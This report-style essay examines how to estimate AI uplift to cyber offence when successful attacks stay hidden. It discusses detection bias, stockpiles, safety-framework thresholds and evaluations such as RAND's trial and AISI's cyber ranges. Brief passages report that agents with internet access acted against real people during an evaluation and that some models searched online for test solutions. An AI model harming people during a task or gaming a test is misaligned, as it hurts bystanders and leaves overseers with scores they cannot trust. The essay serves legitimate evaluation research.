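# Measuring AI uplift to cyber offense when successful attacks stay hidden

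## What is hidden, and why it matters for judging AI

In cyber security, uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would achieve with the best tools without it. The attackers range from intelligence services to ransomware gangs. The AI is mostly large language models, which can now read source code, find flaws in it and write programs that exploit them. The size of the uplift bears on who should have access to a model and how fast defenders need to repair their systems. Uplift is hard to measure because the evidence comes from attacks somebody noticed, and a well-run intrusion can go unnoticed for years, as can the flaw it exploited.

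### The life of a vulnerability

All large programs contain mistakes. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, cites estimates of 3 to 20 mistakes per 1,000 lines of code, falling by a factor of ten or a hundred after thorough review. A mistake is a vulnerability if it lets someone do what the system should forbid. Hardware can have vulnerabilities too.

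Part of the history is public for one vulnerability in Cisco's Catalyst SD-WAN Controller, which organisations use to run the network links between their sites. According to Cisco Talos, the company's threat researchers, an attacker with no credentials could bypass the login and gain administrator privileges by sending the controller a specially written request. Somebody discovered this by 2023 at the latest. Who they were, when they found it and what tools they used are not public.

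Someone who finds a flaw can report it, and Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, describes the usual routine on its page *About this dashboard* (2026). The finder tells the software's maintainers privately, gives them time to write a fix, and the details are published afterwards. Anthropic explains elsewhere that, by convention, the wait is 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the patch if one arrives sooner. Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, will publish after 90 days whether or not a fix exists, and plans to cut the period to 30 days in 2028, according to Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. A disclosed flaw normally gets an entry in the public catalogue, called a CVE, such as CVE-2026-20127 for the Cisco flaw.

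But the finder can also keep the flaw secret, or sell it to someone who will. An actor's stockpile is the set of vulnerabilities and exploits it knows of and has not disclosed, and it is the first gap in the public record. Ablon and Bogart got rare access to data from one stockpile, which belonged to a private research group whose products nation-states use. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and at the end of that period the public still did not know of more than half the flaws they used. Some governments have a formal procedure, called an equities process, for deciding which flaws to keep.

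A flaw that someone has found and kept secret may disappear without leaving any record. A programmer rewriting old code can remove it without noticing it, and a vendor can fix it without announcing that it was a security problem. Alternatively, someone else may find the flaw independently, which is called rediscovery, and report it.

A flaw is of little use to an attacker without an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of it. In the RAND data, the median time to build an exploit was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, and the slowest took 955 days. The Cisco attackers needed more than one step. Investigators think the attackers used their administrator powers to install an older version of the software, took full control through a different flaw that Cisco had already fixed in the newer version, and then restored the newer version.

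The second blank is exploits that are never used. An actor may keep one as a spare, or for a target that never becomes important enough. Researchers also told Ablon and Bogart of vulnerabilities that "just gather dust on the shelf" because they have no practical use and reporting them is a chore. Those can safely be ignored, but working spares matter because an actor with twenty exploits in reserve can do more than an actor with two, even in a year when both carry out the same number of attacks. If AI produced the extra exploits, that is uplift that won't show up in any count of attacks.

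A vulnerability is a zero-day until a public fix exists, and an attack that uses it before then is a zero-day attack. Such an attack becomes known only if someone notices it. In the Cisco case, Talos tells customers to look for signs of compromise that include deleted histories and log files of two bytes or less. Help Net Security's *Threat actor leveraged Cisco SD-WAN zero-day since 2023 (CVE-2026-20127)* (2026) credits the cyber security centre of Australia's signals intelligence agency with reporting the flaw. Talos looked back and found evidence of attacks from 2023 only after that discovery.

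The third blank is the attacks that are never discovered. An attack's detection probability is the chance that it is ever noticed and recorded, and this varies a great deal with the target. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the zero-days exploited in 2025, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) found 14 in "edge devices" such as routers and firewalls, which stand between a network and the internet. They think the true figure is higher, since most of these devices can't run the monitoring software that defenders install on ordinary computers.

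Cisco released its fix on 25 February 2026 (Decipher, *Cisco, NSA Warn of Attacks Targeting Catalyst SD-WAN Zero Day*, 2026). From then on the flaw was no longer a zero-day, although it still worked against anyone slow to install the update. It also became eligible for known-exploited lists, which are public or commercial lists of vulnerabilities with evidence of use in attacks. Analysts draw many of their statistics from these lists, but the dates can mislead. An analyst who sorted attacks by CVE year would place this one in 2026, amid a boom in AI hacking tools, even though the attackers started in 2023, when language models could do far less.

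### Who has reason to hide

Secrecy takes effort, and how much of it an attacker invests depends on what the attacker is after.

An intelligence service usually wants access that lasts. If an intrusion is discovered, the victim removes the intruder, and the vendor's patch then blocks the same flaw at other targets. Charrier and colleagues attribute at least ten of the 2025 zero-days to espionage groups linked to China, which kept long-term access by concentrating on network equipment that is hard to monitor. The same groups are less careful with flaws that are already public or about to be. Google has seen several of them exploit such flaws widely and at about the same time, which makes sense because there is little secrecy left to protect.

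Spyware vendors sell customers the means to break into phones, and their products depend on exploits. A researcher who catches and analyzes a single infection can ruin the product for every customer. Charrier and colleagues note that these vendors increasingly focus on secrecy, and think this probably hinders discovery. Even so, in 2025 Google for the first time attributed more zero-days to these vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups.

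Criminals mostly want money soon, and an extortionist eventually has to reveal the attack to the victim. In 2025, attackers using the name of the CL0P extortion gang broke into companies through Oracle's business software, starting by 9 August at the latest and perhaps on 10 July. Executives began receiving emails about stolen data in late September, so the scheme needed only weeks of secrecy. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that a criminal group had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit and similarly planned to use it in a mass campaign, though errors in the attackers' own implementation probably interfered with the plan.

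Exploits also tend to become easier to see as they change hands. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through 2025. In February, Google's analysts caught a spyware vendor's customer using parts of it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was running it on hacked Ukrainian websites. The analysts obtained the whole kit only at the end of the year, after a criminal group operating from China had put it on a large number of fake finance sites. In their provisional list, 11 of the 23 exploits have no CVE, so a search of the public catalogue would have missed them.

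The record of attacks is therefore biased as well as incomplete. It overrepresents attackers who hit many targets and care little about staying hidden for long, and it includes the least about patient, well-funded ones. Even when an attack is discovered, the attacker often remains unidentified. Google counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, but the breakdown by attacker type that Computer Weekly took from the same review covers only 42.

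### What AI changes

Security researchers have faced this problem for decades. AI makes it urgent because people can now find many more flaws, and only some of those people publish what they find.

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic also keeps a public tally of the flaws its own programme has found in open-source software. As of 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026).

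Even the defenders' side is only partly visible. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the project's results, notes that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find flaws in their own products and quietly patch them, nothing appears in Anthropic's public ledger. Other flaws appear there late because of the 90-day convention, so Anthropic calls disclosed vulnerabilities "a lagging indicator" of what its models can do.

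Attackers rarely publish the vulnerabilities they find, so a table of AI-found vulnerabilities will consist almost entirely of defenders' finds, whichever side finds more. Such a table is good evidence that the models can find flaws, and an attacker with a similar model could presumably find many of the same kind, but it doesn't show how many attackers have done so. The lack of known finds by attackers also doesn't mean much yet. If an attacker used AI in 2026 to find a flaw like Cisco's and hid the exploitation equally well, the first public trace would appear around 2029.

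### Two readings of a quiet record

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found strong evidence that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in cyberattacks. As of February, nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish. By November, Google was describing state and criminal groups with frameworks of several cooperating AI agents, Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*. It also described an AI framework that had turned flaws into working attacks on its own.

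Bengio and colleagues list how much difference AI makes to attacks among their evidence gaps. What is known about attackers' use of AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which "rarely allow for confident attribution" because a trend in them may be due to AI or to something unrelated. A rise in recorded attacks could also mean that defenders have become better at detecting them. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in attacks has been shrinking, and Bengio and colleagues judge that AI appears to have contributed, though probably less than other factors did.

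*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google figures showing that exploitation has grown by almost 100%. Still, little exploitation can be traced to AI, and experts interpret this in two ways.

One reading is that AI has so far added little to real attacks. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a security company that tracks exploited flaws, counted 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic and found evidence of attacks on two. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) put the share of all AI-discovered flaws that had been exploited at about 1% in July, and a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was, for now, helping vulnerability research more than exploitation. A plausible explanation is that attackers already had enough flaws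 to use, so finding many more changes little. Ablon and Bogart thought that many operations, perhaps most, rely on flaws that are already public, and that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

The figures are weaker support than the mechanism, though. They are based on 442 flaws publicly credited to AI, which in practice are flaws that somebody reported so the vendor could fix them. The figures leave out any flaw that an attacker found with AI and kept secret. If such a flaw surfaced later, it would not be counted as AI-discovered unless the attacker left clues.

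On the other reading, AI has helped attackers more than the known cases show. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that for every zero-day traced to AI there are "probably many more" (quoted by Glitchwire). The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives reasons to take this seriously. AI companies can see misuse in their logs, but not when attackers run downloaded models on their own machines. Investigators often don't look closely enough to establish whether AI was used. AI may also help attackers cover their tracks, in which case the probability of detecting an attack falls as the number of attacks rises.

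A count alone does a poor job of separating how many zero-days attackers use from what share defenders notice. Google's count of 90 for 2025 would fit either of two hypothetical cases: attackers used 100 and defenders noticed nine in ten, or attackers used 900 and defenders noticed one in ten. If AI doubled the number used and halved the chance of noticing each one, the expected count would still be 90.

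The second reading also has a weakness. If few traced cases mean good hiding and many mean heavy use, no count could be evidence against it. To be useful as an estimate, it has to predict some other trace that hidden attacks would leave and that would be missing if there were no attacks.

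## Deciding what to estimate

Before looking for traces of hidden attacks, an evaluator has to decide what the traces should measure. "How much does AI help attackers?" is too vague a question because it can have several correct answers. For example, an espionage group could use AI to find three times as many flaws and carry out 50% more attacks, but steal no more than before. The question becomes answerable once the evaluator specifies the attackers, the comparison, the outcome and the date.

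### Stating the quantity

AI can help some kinds of attackers a lot and others very little. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of attack by attackers with different skills and resources. It found no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, so an estimate for ransomware gangs can't be applied to intelligence services.

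Attacks can also increase in different ways. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, where more people become able to launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks grow in scale and speed. Suppose ten groups each carry out four attacks a year. AI could raise the total from 40 to 80 by enabling ten more groups to do the same, or by helping the original ten double their pace. Denying AI to unskilled users might keep the newcomers out, but it would hardly slow the original ten. Newcomers probably also make more mistakes, so a larger share of their attacks would come to light.

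Murray and colleagues split the risk further, into the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They also ask whether AI lets attackers reach larger and better defended victims. A group that used AI to move from attacking small firms to attacking a bank could gain a great deal even if it attacked less often.

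The estimate also depends on the baseline. Some tools that don't use AI are already good, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. An evaluator who compares AI only with a person reading code by hand will therefore overstate AI's uplift. Murray and colleagues use a baseline of little or no AI use. That comparison is clean, but it gets harder to make each year as the last period when attackers worked that way recedes and software changes in other ways.

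Someone deciding whether to release a model may instead want a baseline of what attackers can already do with the models they have. The two baselines can give very different estimates. If ten successive releases each add 10% to what attackers achieve, together they multiply it by about 2.6, even though no single release looks important.

An evaluator could estimate AI's effect on flaws found, working exploits, attacks or harm. Harm is what people ultimately care about, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the common measure for comparing companies' rules, calculated as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. Harm also has the worst data of the four. The paper cites an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses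 reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. The figures differ partly because the larger one is global and includes spending on defence. The larger estimate also leaves out theft of intellectual property, which makes it a poor measure of espionage. Exploits held in reserve show up in neither harm nor attacks, so an evaluator interested in intelligence services also needs to estimate flaws found or exploits stockpiled.

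The date has two parts: the period in which the attacks happened and the day on which somebody counted them. Anyone who counted the zero-day attacks of 2023 at the end of that year missed the Cisco intrusions, which came to light in 2026. Comparing an old year with a recent one therefore overstates the old year's attacks relative to the recent year's, because investigators have had longer to find them.

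A usable question might be, "By what factor did the AI models available in 2026 raise the number of zero-day attacks that espionage groups carried out that year, compared with the number the same groups would have carried out with the best other tools?" The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies include similar detail in their threat scenarios by specifying the attacker, the flaws exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact.

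### What the developers' frameworks leave open

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how dangerous a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards. Most of them don't define uplift for cyber attacks in a way that an evaluator could use.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest. A model reaches the framework's cyber threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A footnote sets the baseline as a world without generative AI. Google doesn't quantify "sufficient" or "severe". The threshold also doesn't specify the attackers, although the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to actors with low to medium resources. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can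 do, which introduces the second baseline.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm in numbers, as thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But its cyber thresholds describe what a model can do. A model counts as "High", for instance, if it automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. As a general rule, OpenAI tracks only dangers that people could not bring about with existing tools, such as those of 2021. The "High" biological threshold repeats that baseline and specifies that the people helped are novices, while the cyber thresholds include neither detail. Anterola and colleagues point out that one model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google's threshold.

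In September 2026 OpenAI applied its higher "Critical" threshold for the first time, to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives strong evidence of the model's capability, which is what the threshold is based on. Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, and in expert-led sessions it found new flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into a full takeover. OpenAI reported no comparison of attackers with and without the model, so the size of the uplift remains unknown. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was by then already rewriting the framework that contains the threshold.

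Anthropic once listed cyber operations as a possible danger in its policy and said the exact threshold was unclear. Anterola and colleagues note that the February 2026 version dropped the category without settling the threshold. Anthropic now covers cyber offence in a separate compliance framework, with tiers of model capability.

Other companies' frameworks are vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored less than 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes one framework whose tiers depend on whether a model provides "significant uplift" or can "uniquely enable"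 a catastrophe.

The companies are more precise about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold of double the normal rate of progress, or two years of baseline progress in one year. OpenAI's equivalent is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The companies can probably be more precise here because they have records of their own research from before and after AI began to help, while the records of cyber attacks are held by the attackers.

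A numerical limit would be useful, even though one could defend the vague wording on the ground that a number nobody can measure isn't much easier to enforce. If a framework set the limit at, say, a doubling of successful attacks by criminal groups, outsiders could at least argue about whether the evidence puts uplift above two, below two, or in a range that includes two.

### A model of what gets recorded

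Suppose an evaluator has settled on a question about attacks and has a count of recorded ones. A simple model connects the count to what attackers did:

*recorded attacks = finds × share turned into exploits and used × detection probability*

Here "finds" are the flaws attackers discover in a year, and each exploited flaw counts as one attack, however many victims it has. The public sees only the product on the left. In the invented example below, attackers adopt AI between the two years.

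| | Before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds | 100 | 300 | × 3 |
| Share used | 0.4 | 0.2 | × 0.5 |
| Attacks carried out | 40 | 60 | × 1.5 |
| Detection probability | 0.5 | 0.33 | × 0.66 |
| Recorded attacks | 20 | about 20 | × 1 |
| Finds left unused | 60 | 240 | × 4 |

In this example, attackers find three times as many flaws and carry out 50% more attacks, but the number of detected attacks stays the same. This is plausible. Attackers could use a smaller share of the flaws they find because they have more flaws than targets, or too few people to run the operations. Defenders could detect a smaller share of attacks because AI helps attackers remove traces, or because a group with many flaws can use each one sparingly.

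That last possibility matters because the model's detection probability applies to the flaw as a whole, and it rises with each extra victim. If every intrusion has a 5% chance of being noticed, independently of the others, a flaw used against one victim has a 5% chance of discovery. That chance rises to about 50% with 14 victims and more than 99% with 100. Attackers therefore partly control the detection probability, because they choose how widely to use a flaw.

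The last column shows which facts an evaluator needs. The changes multiply just as the levels do, so the record stays flat because 3 × 0.5 × 0.66 is about 1. An evaluator doesn't need to know what share of attacks defenders notice if that share is constant, because the number of recorded attacks then grows in proportion to the number carried out. But it is hard to defend the assumption that the share is constant over the years of interest, because AI gives both attackers and defenders new tools.

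Uplift is only the part of the true change that AI caused. Attackers might have found more flaws in the second year anyway, because they hired more people or because there was more software to search. If finds tripled from 100 to 300 but would have risen to 150 without AI, then AI doubled them.

### The stock behind the attacks

Unused finds don't vanish at the end of the year. They go into the stockpile, where they remain until someone else finds them, a programmer rewrites the code or an attack exposes them. The loss rate is the share of the stockpile that goes this way each year, and researchers estimate it partly from how often two parties find the same flaw. A stockpile stops growing when it loses as many flaws in a year as it gains:

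*steady stock = yearly additions ÷ loss rate*

An actor that adds 20 flaws and loses 10% of its stock each year (these numbers are invented too) will end up with 200, because at that size it loses as many as it adds. The average flaw then stays secret for ten years. The loss rate matters as much as the additions do, since halving the loss rate would double the stock, just as doubling the additions would.

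AI affects both the additions and the loss rate. Suppose the actor's own AI doubles its additions to 40, while defenders' AI finds and fixes so many flaws that the loss rate doubles to 20%. The steady stock is still 200. Whether AI has given this actor uplift depends on who goes without AI in the comparison. If only the actor does, its stock falls to 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100, so AI adds 100 flaws to its stock. If everybody does, the stock is 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200, and AI has made no difference. Uplift usually refers to the comparison in which only the attacker goes without AI. But a government asking whether the world would be safer if no such models had been released needs the comparison in which defenders go without it too. In that comparison, AI can even reduce the actor's stock, if defenders' AI raises the loss rate by a larger factor than attackers' AI raises the additions.

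The equation gives the size a stockpile would eventually reach, which can be far from its current size. If additions double to 40 a year and the loss rate stays at 10%, the steady stock is 400. After one year, though, the actor has 220, and it needs about seven years to reach 300. AI tools change every few months, so real stockpiles may never settle. The equation also applies one loss rate to all flaws, but flaws that one AI model found may be easier for another model to find than flaws that took a person's unusual insight.

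### Gaps that follow value

Analysts often work with incomplete data and have standard ways of handling it. If the post loses a fifth of the forms in a survey, the rest still give a fair picture, because the loss has nothing to do with the answers. If young people reply less often, giving extra weight to those who do reply corrects for this, as long as they resemble those who don't.

Attackers try hardest to hide the flaws most valuable to them, so a flaw's value affects whether it appears in the data at all. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", and scaling up from the observed cases can produce a badly wrong estimate of the total.

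Suppose attackers use 90 ordinary zero-days, of which defenders notice half, and 10 prized ones, of which defenders notice a tenth. The record will contain 45 ordinary zero-days and one prized one. An evaluator who infers from the ordinary cases that defenders notice half of all zero-days will double both counts and estimate 92 in total, which is close to the true 100. But the estimate for prized zero-days will be 2 when there are 10, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

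Weighting by type of target has the same problem. An evaluator might count each recorded attack on routers and firewalls several times to allow for the weak monitoring of these devices. This corrects for the device but not for the care an attacker takes, because the attackers who clean up best are missing from the records for every type of device. A larger count of the same kind would miss them too. The evaluator needs either evidence that reaches the public whether or not the attacker wants it to, or an argument about how bad the concealment could be.

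### Why the answer should be a range

Without such an argument, the record supports only a lower limit on the number of attacks. If investigators recorded 20 attacks and identified them correctly, there were at least 20. Setting an upper limit requires assuming a minimum detection rate. If defenders notice at least one attack in ten, there were at most about 200. If the evaluator can't defend any minimum rate, they can't set an upper limit.

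The same reasoning gives a range for uplift. If the record is flat, as in the example, and the evaluator can defend the claim that the detection probability changed by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, then the number of attacks changed by a factor between 0.67 and 2. If attacks would have grown by between 0% and 20% without AI, dividing by that growth gives an uplift factor between about 0.56 and 2. This range includes the example's true change in attacks, a factor of 1.5, but it also includes 1, which would mean no uplift.

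This range stays about as wide when more attacks are recorded, unlike an opinion poll's margin of error, which shrinks as more people are surveyed. Its width comes from what the evaluator doesn't know about detection, so only better evidence on detection or a stronger assumption will narrow it. A single number is legitimate when the evaluator states the assumption behind it and gives reasons to believe it. "Attacks are flat, so AI has added nothing" gives a single estimate, zero, that depends on the unstated assumption that detection has stayed constant.

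An estimate between 0.56 and 2 can still settle some decisions. It rules out a tenfold increase, and it would be enough for someone whose limit was a factor of three. Officials can't do much else with a range that wide, but they also can't wait forever for a better one. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed.

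Another way to get a more definite answer is to ask experts how likely the values within the range are. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure for turning such judgments into a probability distribution for the overall risk. The result depends on the experts' opinions where data can't narrow the range, so readers also need to see the range without those opinions. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about one scenario, the estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities of success. They also varied more as the AI capabilities in question grew.

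## Measuring capability in controlled tests

An attack's chance of success is easier to measure than the number of attackers. An evaluator can build a target, let people or AI models attack it, and record every attempt, without waiting for anyone to catch a real attacker.

Evaluators measure capability in three main ways. They run randomised trials in which people attempt the same tasks with and without AI, they let models attack practice networks, and they have models search real software for unknown flaws.

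### People with and without AI

A randomised trial fits the definition of uplift best because it includes people who work without AI. The evaluator randomly assigns each participant to work with or without AI, and gives everyone the same tasks and time. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally skilled, so the difference in their results is an estimate of what the AI added.

RAND ran such a trial between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 157 participants, some novices and some with technical backgrounds. Half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. All participants worked on three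 attack chains, sequences of tasks that together make up a whole operation. The tasks covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5. The estimates for completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the uplift was zero. If each group had 40 novices, for example, chance could easily shift the difference by 20 points either way, so a measured 18 would be consistent with a true effect of zero or of more than 30. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains are useless for measuring small differences. The low completion rate does suggest that 2025 chatbots couldn't get an unskilled person through a difficult attack.

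AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because the AI seemed to give people basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work at every step. If the same holds outside the trial, models of that generation did more to increase the number of people who could start an attack than to help attackers get further.

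Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they cover only the people who finished. AI may have helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, which would lower the AI group's average speed and make the figures understate how much AI sped up individual participants.

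A larger comparison found a different pattern, with the largest gains among elite teams. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that the AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as human-only teams overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. However, teams were not randomly assigned to use AI. Those able to set up a good agent were probably better hackers to begin with, so AI may not explain all of the 4.1-fold difference.

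RAND's results were soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same challenges using the models of April 2026. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

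The follow-up used newer models than the trial, and it ran them in Claude Code, which executes commands itself and reacts to the results. Participants in the trial had to read a chatbot's advice, carry it out and describe what happened. The follow-up can't show how much each change contributed. At least one model also had an easier task than it should have, because it used progress another model had already made on the target.

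The follow-up had no human participants, so it didn't measure uplift directly, but uplift can be inferred by combining its results with the trial's. If almost no novice can finish a hard challenge without AI, and anyone who can install Claude Code can finish it within an hour, then the uplift for novices on that challenge is close to 100 percentage points. A better model can't raise that much further, so these challenges can no longer be used to measure progress.

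### Attacks on practice networks

AISI also tests models working alone. Many of its tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. AISI reports that no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and that a year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

To get a trend from such tasks, AISI estimates how long each would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time for this length of 4.7 months as of February 2026, down from the 8 months estimated in November 2025. The tasks then became too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The human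 times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

A real intrusion involves many steps in a row, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. The evaluators give a model a goal and a starting point, limit how much text it can read and write, and repeat the attempt several times. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines. The Decoder reports that AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

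The newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI expected the range to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

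| Range | Model | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated "Critical" in September. Twelve successes out of twelve are good evidence of reliability on this network, because a model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in every run. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on a different one.

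Test results also depend on the starting conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a configuration mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to navigate. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start from a foothold.

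Internet access is harder to get right. AISI used to give agents access in some tests because a real attacker would have it, but in one evaluation agents used it to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls that followed. The Decoder reports that some models had also searched online for the solutions, which can inflate their scores. Zero Energy's models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up solutions, but they also couldn't use the internet as real attackers routinely do.

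Unlike RAND's trial, these runs have no comparison group. The model supplies the whole attack for somebody who couldn't have attacked Zero Energy at all, while an experienced team that could have broken in anyway gains only the time and money saved. AISI's results don't include a human team's time on the same network, so they don't show how large that saving is. As Thesis9 points out, building a test is a different job from passing it, so the five months AISI spent building the range are not a baseline for the model's five-hour best run, although some press coverage compared the two.

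### Unknown flaws in real software

Practice networks are artificial, so evaluators also have models look for flaws in software that people use. The model reads the code and proposes vulnerabilities, and someone then has to check which are real because there is no answer key. The main advantage is that the model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about before.

When Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing in April, it reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* adds that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security tasks and that its skill came from general training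 in coding and reasoning.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the first detailed results, from May. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

Anthropic and six independent security firms then checked 1,752 of those 6,202. For each one, a reviewer reproduced the problem, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a report for the maintainers. The reviewers found that 90.6% were real flaws and that 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and estimated that nearly 3,900 were serious flaws. The estimate is reasonable if the unchecked ones are of similar quality, but it would be too high if reviewers started with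 the most convincing ones.

VulnCheck doubts that the later results are as accurate as they appear. By November, Anthropic reported that 94.2% of checked findings were real. Its ledger of 37,966 findings also listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals, and VulnCheck questions how the percentage accounts for these. Together they make up about 5% of the ledger, too few to change the results much unless many unchecked findings also turn out to be duplicates or are withdrawn. VulnCheck also notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, refused to accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. Those reports came from a scanner that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so a higher rejection rate isn't surprising.

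Some of Glasswing's results come close to measuring uplift. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, but part of that increase could come from extra staff and attention, since joining the project gave them a reason to look harder. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, after finding fewer than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Because the baseline is an earlier AI model, this comparison leaves out whatever uplift Opus 4.6 had already provided.

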